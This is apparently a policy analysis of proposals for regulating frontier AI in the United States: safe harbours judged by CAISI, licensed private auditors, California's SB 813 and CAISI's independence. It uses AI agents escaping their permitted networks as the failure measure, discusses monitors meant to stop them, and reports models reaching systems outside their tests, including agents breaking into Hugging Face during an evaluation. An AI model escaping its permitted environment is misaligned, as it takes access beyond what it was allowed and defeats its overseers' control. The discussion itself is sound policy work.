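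Any bill would have to settle whether a developer keeps its protection when CAISI raises its standard. Suppose a model qualifies in March, the standard rises in September, and the model causes harm in November. If the developer lost its protection in September, it would have to improve or withdraw a model that customers already rely on. If it kept the protection for as long as it sold the model, it would have a reason to go on selling the old one. A grace period of a few months might be a reasonable compromise.

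Other members of Congress have worked on plans that would displace state law more directly. A bipartisan draft in June proposed preempting state law for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also have established CAISI in law, directed it to write voluntary best practices, and authorised $100 million a year for it, about ten times its current budget. CAISI's authority would have ended after three years, according to ArcaMax's copy of the same story.

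In July, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced a bill that would create a regulator. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frontier developers and could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Steptoe's summary. By September, Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would also override state AI laws.

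If Congress exempted every developer from state law, CAISI, the referee in Liccardo's proposal, would lose much of what it can offer developers, because it could no longer use that exemption as a reward. The FRONTIER Act would leave a referee more to offer, because it would only stop states from adding new duties on transparency about catastrophic risk.

### Four developers and 500 tasks

For example, CAISI could give agents from four developers 500 tasks each, chosen at random from a large pool. It would count a failure whenever an agent left its permitted network.

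| Developer | Failures | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2% | 1.1% to 3.6% |
| B | 25 | 5% | 3.4% to 7.3% |
| C | 30 | 6% | 4.2% to 8.4% |
| D | 100 | 20% | 16.7% to 23.7% |

The intervals allow for luck in the choice of tasks. If CAISI repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the agent's true failure rate across the whole pool. For a failure rate p on n tasks, with z = 1.96, this formula gives the two ends of the interval:

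[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

D is clearly the worst and A is very probably the best, but the test can't show which of B and C is better. If B and C had the same true failure rate, a gap of at least five failures would still appear about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true failure rates of 5% and 6%, CAISI would need to give each agent more than 8,000 tasks.

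CAISI also has to turn "best practice" into a rule, and several sensible rules give different results.

| Rule for qualifying | Who qualifies |
|---|---|
| Match the best score, 2% | A |
| Show no statistically clear difference from A | A |
| Have an interval that overlaps A's | A, B |
| Score 5% or less | A, B |
| Have an entire interval below 5% | A |
| Score no worse than the average, 8.25% | A, B, C |

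B is the most delicate case. It qualifies under the third rule because its interval just overlaps A's. But it fails under the second because, in a direct comparison, luck alone would produce a gap as large as the one between A and B only about once in 100 tests. Both rules sound like "about as good as the best", so a lawyer for B could dispute a decision to use the second.

Under the 5% rule, B gets full protection and C gets none, because of five tasks out of 500. More tasks would make the scores more precise, but they wouldn't determine where to set the threshold. CAISI would have to decide whether it is worse to protect a model that isn't good enough or to deny protection to one that is.

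### What is the safe harbour worth?

A safe harbour is only as valuable as the liability it removes, and state laws written for frontier AI create little liability. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they manage catastrophic risks (Orzechowski, Touma and colleagues, 2026, *Zooming In On AI*). A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could help cause a single incident that kills or badly injures more than 50 people or destroys property worth over $1 billion. Amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill.

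Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that several other states had also shifted their frontier AI bills away from liability and towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill.

Most of the money at stake is therefore probably in ordinary lawsuits. Another California law, AB 316, stops a defendant from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The injured person must still prove that the system caused the harm and that the harm was foreseeable, according to Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense*. Liccardo's phrase "liability under state law" is broad enough to cover such lawsuits, but only a bill's text could confirm that it does.

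To see how the safe harbour might change behaviour, suppose state courts would make C pay an average of $40 million a year for harm from escaped agents, and that every developer's payments are proportional to its failure rate. D, which fails 20% of the time, would then expect to pay about $133 million a year.

C could get down to 5% by spending $20 million a year on better monitoring. Under ordinary liability, this would cut its payments by only a sixth, or about $7 million, so it wouldn't spend the money. If CAISI set the bar at 5%, the same improvement would eliminate all $40 million of C's payments, so C would invest and come out $20 million ahead.

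D would need to spend $150 million a year to reach 5%, but would save only $133 million. Even with the safe harbour, then, D, the most dangerous of the four developers, would keep its weaker controls and go on paying damages.

A looser bar could do more good. If D could reach 8% for $90 million a year, it would have a reason to meet an 8% bar, since it would still save $133 million. D's failures would fall by 60%, preventing about $80 million of harm, as measured by the damages courts would have awarded. That is 12 times as much as C's improvement would prevent under the stricter bar. CAISI could start at 8% and tighten the bar later, but it would have to guess at the developers' costs, which they have good reason to exaggerate.

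If the safe harbour covered only penalties like those in SB 53, C would be weighing $20 million of spending against a maximum penalty of $1 million, and it would probably do nothing. The plan works best when state law is strict. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reported that on 18 November California recommended legislation with safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers. If the state adopted it, developers would gain more from a safe harbour. But the federal government has "actively opposed" state attempts to regulate frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and could still make a safe harbour less valuable before any referee exists.

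### Japan's refrigerators

Since 1999, Japan's Top Runner programme has based energy-efficiency standards on the best products on the market. For each type of product, officials and advisers look at the most efficient model on sale, allow for likely technical progress, and set a target for a date usually three to ten years away. By then, the average efficiency of the products each manufacturer ships must meet it. The government can publicly name a company that falls short, order it to improve, and finally impose a small fine.

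The results looked very good. Japan's energy ministry reported that refrigerators used 55% less electricity in 2004 than in 1998, against an expected fall of about 30%. Televisions used about 26% less in 2003 than in 1997, against an expected 16%.

These figures compare new products with old ones, so they don't show how much manufacturers would have improved without the programme. Beating the targets by so much could mean that the programme worked well or that the targets were too easy. Some of the measured improvement in refrigerators may also not have reduced household electricity use. Japan replaced its refrigerator test in 2006 because the old one showed much lower electricity use than people were getting at home.

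Top Runner gives companies years to catch up, whereas Liccardo's plan would reward the leaders at once and leave the rest exposed. Several years would be too long for frontier AI, but a shorter notice period could give C time to plan its spending. Top Runner also has an easier quantity to measure, because refrigerators' energy use has an agreed unit, the kilowatt-hour, but the refrigerator test still went wrong.

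Judging an AI company by the average safety of its models would be risky. Averaging can work for refrigerators, because a kilowatt-hour saved on one makes up for a kilowatt-hour wasted on another. But if a developer offers one model that rarely helps with cyberattacks and another that often does, criminals will choose the second. CAISI would have to judge each model separately, as Liccardo proposes.

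### Yardstick competition

The economist Andrei Shleifer showed in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985) that a regulator can set good incentives without knowing what improvements cost. He imagined a regulator that sets prices for several similar local monopolies, such as water companies, and wants them to cut their costs. The regulator doesn't know how much they could save, but it can compare them with one another.

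Suppose each company sells 100 units that cost $10 each to produce, and can cut the cost of each unit by x dollars by spending 10x² dollars on improvements. The best cut is $5, which costs $250 and saves $500. Any further cut would cost more than it saved. If the regulator set each company's price equal to that company's own unit cost, a company that made the $5 cut would have to lower its price by $5. It would lose the $250 it spent, so it would not make the cut.

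Shleifer's regulator sets each company's price at the average cost of the other companies. It also pays each one a lump sum equal to what the others spent, on average, on improvements. A company's own savings don't lower its price, so it keeps every dollar it saves and cuts its costs by the full $5. Once all the companies have done this, each charges $5 and the lump sum covers the $250 it spent. A company that didn't cut its costs would lose $500 on its sales and receive a lump sum of only $250.

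Liccardo's plan lacks this separation, because the leader's result sets the bar for the leader too. If A cut its failure rate from 2% to 1%, it would get no extra protection, and CAISI might expect 1% from A's next model. A could do better by keeping the improvement to itself until a rival caught up. Liccardo could answer that A's rivals would lose their protection if the bar rose, and some of their customers would move to A. That might give A enough reason to reveal the improvement, but only if customers cared which suppliers had a safe harbour.

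CAISI could apply Shleifer's idea by comparing each developer with the average of its rivals and reducing its liability in proportion to its lead. For example, a developer could be excused 10% of its liability for every percentage point by which it beats that average.

| Developer | Own failure rate | Rivals' average | Liability removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 10.3% | 83% |
| B | 5% | 9.3% | 43% |
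| C | 6% | 9.0% | 30% |
| D | 20% | 4.3% | None |

A would now gain from improving, since a failure rate of 1% would remove 93% of its liability. The five tasks that separate B from C would also matter much less. But D's very poor score makes the other three look good. If D left the market, A's protection would fall from 83% to 35% without any change in its model. If A were instead compared with the median score of its rivals, its protection would fall only from 40% to 35%.

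The theory also works best when companies are alike. Shleifer suggested correcting for measurable differences, such as the kind of area a company serves. The differences between AI developers are harder to correct for. For example, a model that runs code all day has more chances to escape than one that answers questions about recipes. With only four developers to compare, CAISI would have little data to work out a fair correction.

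### When the best practice isn't good enough

The safest model in an industry may still be unsafe, so a referee that ranks companies' controls could give first place to a company whose model is unsafe. If A's agent failed as often in real use as it did in the test, it would escape 20,000 times in a million tasks. The example is plausible because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside their tests.

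Courts can already hold a whole industry's practice inadequate. In 1928 two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the weather warnings, and most tug operators didn't provide one. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held the tugs' owner liable anyway, reasoning that an entire trade can be too slow to adopt a useful precaution. Liccardo's safe harbour would stop a state court from reaching the same conclusion about any model that met the best practice.

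The simplest fix is a minimum standard that even the leader must meet to qualify. Without one, the law could reward an industry in which every developer was careless. CAISI might refuse to name any model in the category until at least one developer could reliably stop an escaped agent within a minute. Liccardo's piece doesn't include such a minimum, and setting one would require some of the knowledge he thinks governments lack. But identifying plainly inadequate controls is easier than saying exactly how safe a model should be.

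### Gaming the comparison

A safe harbour worth $40 million a year would give developers a strong reason to train their models for CAISI's test. Keeping the tasks secret and replacing them often would help, but Japan's refrigerators show that a product can perform better on an official test than at home even when the test has no secrets to steal.

CAISI could compare test results with what happens after release. If B scored 5% in the test but its agents escaped in real use three times as often as those of developers with similar scores, CAISI could suspend B's protection until it found out why. If reporting were voluntary, this would punish honest companies, since B could keep its protection by not reporting escapes. Reporting incidents would therefore have to be a condition of the safe harbour, with heavy penalties for hiding them.

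Developers could also keep the standard low by improving slowly together. If all four stayed at 6%, 6% would be the best practice, and they would all qualify without spending anything. An agreement to do this would probably break antitrust law, but a few large companies might manage it without one, just by watching one another.

According to Steptoe, a bill before Congress would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information about AI security risks or agree to delay high-risk models, as long as their only purpose is to reduce those risks. A secret agreement to spend little on safeguards wouldn't qualify. But the companies that signed the White House accord have already agreed to meet, and people who meet regularly to discuss safety can also learn how little their rivals plan to spend on it.

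A newcomer could break up such an arrangement, because it would gain customers by outperforming companies that had stopped improving. CAISI could also look beyond the large developers when deciding what counts as best practice. If a university built a monitor that halved escapes at a reasonable cost, CAISI could raise the standard even though no frontier developer used the monitor yet. The main attraction of Liccardo's plan is that it ties the standard to what competitors actually do. Looking beyond the large developers would weaken that tie, but it would make holding back much less profitable.

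### Who pays the people harmed?

Suppose A's agent escapes during training and destroys a small payroll company's records, costing the company $3 million. Today the company could sue A under state law. If A had a safe harbour, the company might get nothing, even if one of A's engineers had carelessly switched off a monitor that morning.

When a customer runs the model, the injured company may be able to sue the customer instead of the developer. California's AB 316 applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI system. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. In such a case, the developer is also the user, and there may be nobody else to sue.

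Fewer accidents could make up for the lost compensation, but they might not. Suppose courts make developers pay for only a fifth of the harm their agents cause, because many victims can't prove where it came from or can't afford a lawsuit. C's $40 million in payments then represents $200 million of harm, and victims bear the other $160 million. If the 5% bar leads C to improve, the harm falls by a sixth to $167 million, but victims bear all of it, which is $7 million more than before.

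D's victims would do better under the 8% bar. Harm from D's agents would fall from $667 million to $267 million, so even with no compensation, its victims would bear losses of $267 million instead of $533 million. In general, victims as a group gain only if harm falls by a larger share than the courts would have compensated. That share is 20% for both C and D. Harm would fall by 60% for D but only 17% for C, so C's victims would be worse off.

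Protection for A and B is harder to justify. Both already meet the 5% bar, so they would get it without improving anything, and their victims would lose about $47 million a year in compensation. The public would get something in return only if the rising bar made A and B improve faster than they otherwise would.

Congress could soften the safe harbour into a presumption that a developer that meets the best practice took reasonable care. The payroll company could overturn the presumption by proving that the engineer switched off the monitor. According to Steptoe, a bill called the AI LEAD Act would create a federal right to sue AI developers. A safe harbour from state law might leave that right intact.

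A compensation fund is another possibility. In 1986 Congress limited lawsuits against vaccine makers and set up a programme that pays people injured by certain vaccines without requiring them to prove fault. A tax on each dose funds it. AI developers with a safe harbour could pay into a similar fund, and those with higher failure rates could pay more, which would also give A a reason to keep improving. But each of these changes makes the safe harbour worth less to developers. If C had to pay $33 million a year into the fund once it reached 5%, it would save only $7 million by qualifying, so it would no longer spend the $20 million.

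The government could avoid this conflict by paying for the reward. CAISI already helps the General Services Administration evaluate AI systems before agencies buy them, and agencies could prefer models that meet the best practice. If that preference brought C an extra $25 million a year in profit, C would spend the $20 million and the payroll company would keep its right to sue. But federal contracts may be too small to sway the largest developers, and a company that doesn't sell to the government would have no reason to take part.

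## Should the state test AI systems itself or license private auditors?

Under Liccardo's plan, CAISI would run the tests itself. The June 2026 draft law from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would instead have CAISI license private auditors, which it calls independent verification organisations, to do most of the checking.

### A market for regulators

The draft resembles an idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. A government would decide what result it wants, such as fewer than one escaped agent per million tasks, and license several private regulators, either companies or non-profits. Each AI developer would buy the services of one of them.

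The private regulators would decide how to achieve the result. One might build monitoring hardware while another wrote risk assessment software. A regulator that achieved the same safety at a lower price would win clients, so each would have a reason to look for better methods. Hadfield and Clark wrote in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that they did not expect this to work in all circumstances.

A developer might also prefer whichever regulator is easiest to satisfy. In Hadfield and Clark's design, private regulators can't compete on leniency, because the government sets the result they must all achieve and checks whether they do. A regulator that falls short can lose its licence. Whether this threat works depends on how often the government would notice a failure.

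Suppose an auditor makes $10 million a year from its licence and expects to keep it for five years, so losing it would cost $50 million. Going easy on one client would bring in an extra $4 million. If the auditor loses its licence when caught, it breaks even when the government catches 8% of lenient audits. At 5%, leniency costs the auditor $2.5 million on average and is still profitable, but at 10% the average cost rises to $5 million and the auditor does better by being strict.

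Lenient audits are hard to catch when the harm is rare. If an auditor's clients run a 5% risk of catastrophe each year, there is still a 60% chance that ten years will pass without one. The government therefore has to judge the auditor's work directly instead of waiting for results, and that takes many of the same skills as auditing. It also needs enough licensed auditors to be able to close one. If there were only two, revoking a licence might leave some developers with nobody to audit them.

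### The draft Great American AI Act

The audit rules in *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) apply to "large frontier developers", which are developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Each would have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Each would also have to hire a licensed auditor within a year of the law's passage and every six months after that.

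The auditor would check whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. An auditor can establish the first largely from records and interviews, but the second requires a referee's judgement.

To get a licence, an auditor would have to show CAISI that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its tests and methods. CAISI would have to revoke the licence if those methods became obsolete or if models the auditor had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. Developers would have to give auditors unredacted records and access to staff and systems, subject to reasonable security rules. The auditors' reports would go to CAISI, which would publish only summaries of the findings across developers.

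Trahan's office argues in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that private organisations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". That may be true, but CAISI would have to approve the auditors' methods and notice when those methods went out of date, so the auditors' agility would be of limited use if CAISI were slow.

The draft would preempt only state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It would not affect ordinary lawsuits or state laws on how people deploy and use AI. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican congressman, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

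The audit requirement, like the preemption, would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. This would force Congress to look at the results, but a developer that waited until the deadline for its first audit would undergo only about four audits before the requirement expired. The three-year limit would also weaken the threat of losing a licence. An auditor with two years left at $10 million a year has $20 million to lose instead of $50 million, so the government would have to catch 20% of lenient audits instead of 8%.

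### What happens if a developer ignores its auditor?

Suppose an auditor tells a developer that its monitors are too weak to catch an escaping agent and recommends better ones. Under the June draft, the developer would have 30 days to send CAISI a report on what it had done or planned to do, with the auditor's signed opinion on whether that was enough. Within another two weeks, it would tell the auditor what action, if any, it had taken.

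A developer could be penalized up to $1 million for each day that it failed to hire an auditor, blocked the auditor's access, withheld the report or lied in it. The developer could reject the auditor's advice and still comply, for example by writing that it disagreed about the monitors and would keep them.

CAISI could respond by ordering another audit, and its regulations could specify when corrective action is mandatory, although the draft sets no clear penalty for refusing. The Attorney General could sue a developer that broke its own framework. An auditor would also have to alert the Attorney General within seven days if a developer's failure to comply with the audit rules posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But a developer with a weak framework could follow it and comply with every audit rule, so the draft is least effective when the framework itself is weak, which is also when the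 auditor's second question is most important.

July's successor to the draft, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the auditors instead of CAISI. The bill has two tiers of developers, measured over the previous three years:

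| | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly audit of whether it follows its framework |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The yearly audit, plus a licensed auditor's report on whether its safeguards are adequate, at least every six months |

Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. A developer that defied an order suspending its model could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violated the order could go to prison for up to ten years. If there were no imminent catastrophic risk, the developer could reject the auditor's advice as long as its framework met the government's minimum requirements. But it would have to publish the auditor's report with sensitive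 parts removed, so customers and courts might learn about the weak monitors.

Under the June draft, an auditor could also lose its licence because a client ignored its warnings. The July bill excuses an auditor that identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, concluded in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) that the bill was better than the draft but not yet good enough.

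One weakness is that the bill doesn't give auditors a clear result to judge. It defines safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose two auditors agree that a model will bring $20 billion in benefits and that a disaster would cost $1 trillion. The first puts the chance of disaster at 1%, an expected loss of $10 billion, and passes the model. The second puts it at 3%, an expected loss of $30 billion, and fails it. Nobody can reliably tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk for something that has never happened, so the developer could hire the first auditor and the government would struggle to prove that auditor wrong. Hadfield and Clark's market requires the government to set a clear result, but the bill leaves the hardest part of that job to the auditors.

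### California makes the audits optional

California's SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill on "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", according to Plural Policy's *SB 813*. These private bodies would have certified AI systems, and certification could have protected developers in civil lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. The plan offered developers much the same reward as Liccardo's safe harbour, but with private bodies in CAISI's role.

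The bill changed a great deal before it passed. The January 2026 version would have created a state commission on AI standards, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). The same analysis names Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, as the bill's source. The commission, made up of public officials and experts from industry and universities, would have written voluntary standards, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes two sets of standards, one for complying with state law and a more demanding one for systems that went well beyond it.

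When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, the bill no longer included the commission that some summaries of the law still describe. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating auditors. The agency must also convene working groups, including safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify standards.

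No developer has to hire a designated auditor. If someone sues a developer, an audit that followed the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The legal protection in the original bill has therefore shrunk to roughly what a developer already gets in a negligence case by following any published standard.

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. A buyer could use the registry to find an auditor and SB 813's designation to judge the auditor's expertise.

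McNerney's office called SB 813 the first AI safety law of its kind in the country. It will probably do little about careless developers, who can decline an audit. Its main benefit may be to create a supply of vetted auditors before any government makes audits compulsory. If California enacts the legislation it recommended on 18 November, designated auditors would be an obvious choice to carry out the continuing oversight of developers.

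Trahan's office named Illinois's SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the leading state laws that the June draft would turn into national standards on transparency, auditing and whistleblower protection. The FRONTIER Act would indefinitely stop states from imposing new audit duties on developers, so a state that found the federal audits too weak could not require stricter ones. SB 813 would probably survive because it requires nothing of developers.

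### The breast implants nobody tested

Europe has relied on private certifiers for medical devices since the 1990s. A manufacturer chooses and pays a state-approved certifier, called a notified body. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland to certify its breast implants.

In March 2010, French state inspectors investigating reports of ruptures found that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Surgeons had put PIP implants into several hundred thousand women worldwide. TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. According to the facts before the EU's Court of Justice, it never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected in those years.

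Earl Howe, a British health minister, reviewed the affair in 2012 and blamed deliberate fraud by PIP. He found that British officials had acted appropriately, but he wanted closer supervision of certifiers and better evidence on how devices perform in patients. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that the law had not generally required TÜV to make surprise visits or test implants, but that TÜV had to act if evidence suggested a problem. In 2021 the Paris court of appeal found TÜV negligent. TÜV maintained that it had followed the rules and that PIP had deceived it too.

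An AI developer could do something similar by giving its auditor a model with strong safeguards and selling a version with weaker ones. An auditor can guard against this by copying the model, without notice, from the servers that customers use. It can also check that the weights it tested have the same digital fingerprint as the weights in use, though this would not reveal a change in the software around the model. The June draft would give auditors access "upon request", which would warn the developer in advance.

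European law now requires surprise audits of makers of higher-risk medical devices at least once every five years. The PIP case is weaker evidence that governments should do all the testing themselves, because state inspectors found the fraud only after surgeons had reported ruptured implants. The AI equivalent of those reports would be incident reports that reach someone with the power to inspect.

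### Boeing's own inspectors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers' employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. Boeing employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down.

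The inquiries that followed disagreed about how much to blame delegation. An international panel of aviation regulators reported in October 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments and had been too little involved to understand the risk. It found that about 45 FAA staff oversaw a delegated programme of about 1,500 people at Boeing, and it saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on some of the people in the programme. In January 2020 a committee appointed by the Department of Transportation concluded that the delegation system was sound.

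The House transportation committee's majority staff was harsher in September 2020, blaming faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated in a simulator, and he considered the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about this but did not report it. Congress kept this system of delegation but required the FAA to approve each employee and banned companies from interfering with their work.

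The people certifying the 737 MAX worked for its maker, so the case is stronger evidence against self-assessment than against independent auditors. The FAA's role is more relevant to AI. It kept the legal power to refuse approval but lost track of what it was approving. The same could happen to CAISI if it read auditors' reports without testing any models itself.

The FAA had delegated certification work partly to save money. Its acting head told the Senate in March 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Cost is a weaker reason to delegate AI testing, because only a handful of companies build frontier models and testing them would be a much smaller job than certifying every American aircraft.

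### State testers and private auditors

| | State testers | Licensed auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | By consent today; can use classified information | By law, under the June draft |
| Expertise | Can compare every developer | Can pay more, but may see only their clients |
| Cost | Taxpayers or fees | Developers, plus the cost of supervision |
| Main conflict of interest | Political and industry pressure | Fear of losing the client |

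The difference in access is a legal one, and Congress could remove it by giving CAISI the same right to enter a company that the June draft gives private auditors. State testers would still have one lasting advantage, because some tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons depend on classified knowledge of what attackers can already do, which the government will share with few private firms.

Developers may be less open with a tester that can punish them. To reassure them, the June draft would bar governments from regulating companies based on information those companies give CAISI. But it would also require CAISI to refer audit findings to the Attorney General for enforcement, and the two clauses seem to conflict.

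Private auditors can probably hire experts more easily than CAISI, which has a small budget. But they would recruit from the same small group of people as the developers, and an auditor who hopes to work for a developer later has a reason to go easy on it. State testers can have the same conflict of interest, but they see more companies' systems. A team that has tested five companies' monitors will notice when a sixth company's are unusually weak.

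Private auditors have a worse conflict of interest if the developer chooses and pays them. The June draft would require auditors to disclose their funding and prove their independence, and SB 813 bars a designated auditor from accepting a fee that depends on the result. But a developer could still respond to an unfavourable audit by hiring someone else next time. The outside auditors promised in September's White House accord would not be licensed, so they could not be disciplined by having a licence revoked.

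### Auditing the auditors

A mixed design would keep private auditors but have the state check a sample of their work. The best evidence for it comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did.

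For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and remeasured some of the chimneys they had tested. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants they audited polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Measuring smoke is also much easier than judging an AI safety framework.

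CAISI could copy most of this. The June draft would already let it collect fees from large developers, so it could pay auditors from a fund and assign them at random. But random assignment would weaken the market Hadfield and Clark propose, in which auditors improve their methods to win clients. As a compromise, developers could choose their auditors and CAISI could repeat some of the audits.

Auditing five developers twice a year at $3 million per audit would cost $30 million a year. CAISI could repeat two of the ten audits, chosen at random, for another $6 million. If a repeat exposed a lenient audit half the time, CAISI would catch 10% of lenient audits. That would deter the auditor with $50 million to lose but not the one with $20 million to lose.

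The United States already checks financial auditors in this way. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, and its inspectors re-examine a sample of audits. They found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023. The inspectors pick some audits because they are risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Even so, the board found many mistakes by established firms with licences and reputations to protect, without redoing every company's accounts.

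Both the June draft and the FRONTIER Act would let the government order an extra audit to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, but neither requires it to do so regularly. Regular checks would be especially important because both proposals would protect licensed auditors from almost every lawsuit after a catastrophe. A victim could sue only over death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Some protection is reasonable, since few auditors could insure themselves against a billion-dollar disaster, but under these rules courts would do little to punish careless audits.

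A second private auditor could repeat some of the audits, but it would depend on the same few clients for its income. CAISI would therefore need its own testers who could run a frontier model, attack its safeguards and explain to a developer's lawyers why the first audit was wrong.

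## Could a referee agency stay independent, competent and fast enough?

Most of the plans for checking frontier developers rely on CAISI as a tester, a licensing office or a referee. But in 2026, CAISI lost two directors, stopped publishing its assessments of particular models and had little influence on the government's biggest decisions about them. It also has much less money than its British counterpart, and the companies it tests replace their best models every few months.

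### Two directors and a halt to publication

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI, but he was gone in four days. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed him partly because of hostility to Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department said only that it had decided to go in a different direction, and that it praised the scientific leadership of his replacement, Chris Fall.

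Fall resigned in July after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the department expected to announce a new director within weeks, and an official there said Fall's appointment had always been temporary. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that CAISI still had no permanent head in November and that the director of NIST was doing both jobs.

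In June the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story, adds that CAISI also had to take down the announcement of its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The agencies finished the order's testing framework by the start of August, but three months later the Associated Press reported that CAISI was still not publishing its research. CAISI did ask for comments on a draft about measuring uplift in late November, but the draft describes a method and contains no information about a particular model that a hospital or an insurer could use.

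CAISI also had little say when the government restricted a model for the first time. That June, a Commerce Department order made Anthropic block foreign users from its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department lifted the order nearly three weeks later. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days before Anthropic took the models offline, but Transformer found little sign that the results affected the outcome. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Amazon had taken its concerns about Anthropic's safety to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who doesn't directly oversee AI testing. Bessent and the White House chief of staff later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

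### Should elected officials decide?

The White House has described all this as coordination. Its spokeswoman said in June that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Some people quoted by the Associated Press thought being closer to the president might bring CAISI more prominence and money.

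There is a good democratic argument for this arrangement. Cutting off foreign access to a model affects trade, alliances and intelligence work, and a laboratory that measures hacking ability has no special knowledge of these areas. Voters can also remove a president who gets the balance wrong, which they can't do with a CAISI scientist. Secrecy can be reasonable too, because criminals could use a public ranking of models by their skill at finding software flaws to choose one.

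But the argument justifies presidential control over the decision better than control over the evidence. Suppose CAISI finds that a new model completes 30 of 100 simulated attacks, up from 10 for the previous model. The president might still allow its release because banks need it to find their own flaws before attackers do, and that would be a legitimate choice. It would not be legitimate to change the 30 to a 10 or hide the result, because voters could no longer judge the choice. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told the Associated Press that officials should explain such decisions publicly and that they aren't doing so.

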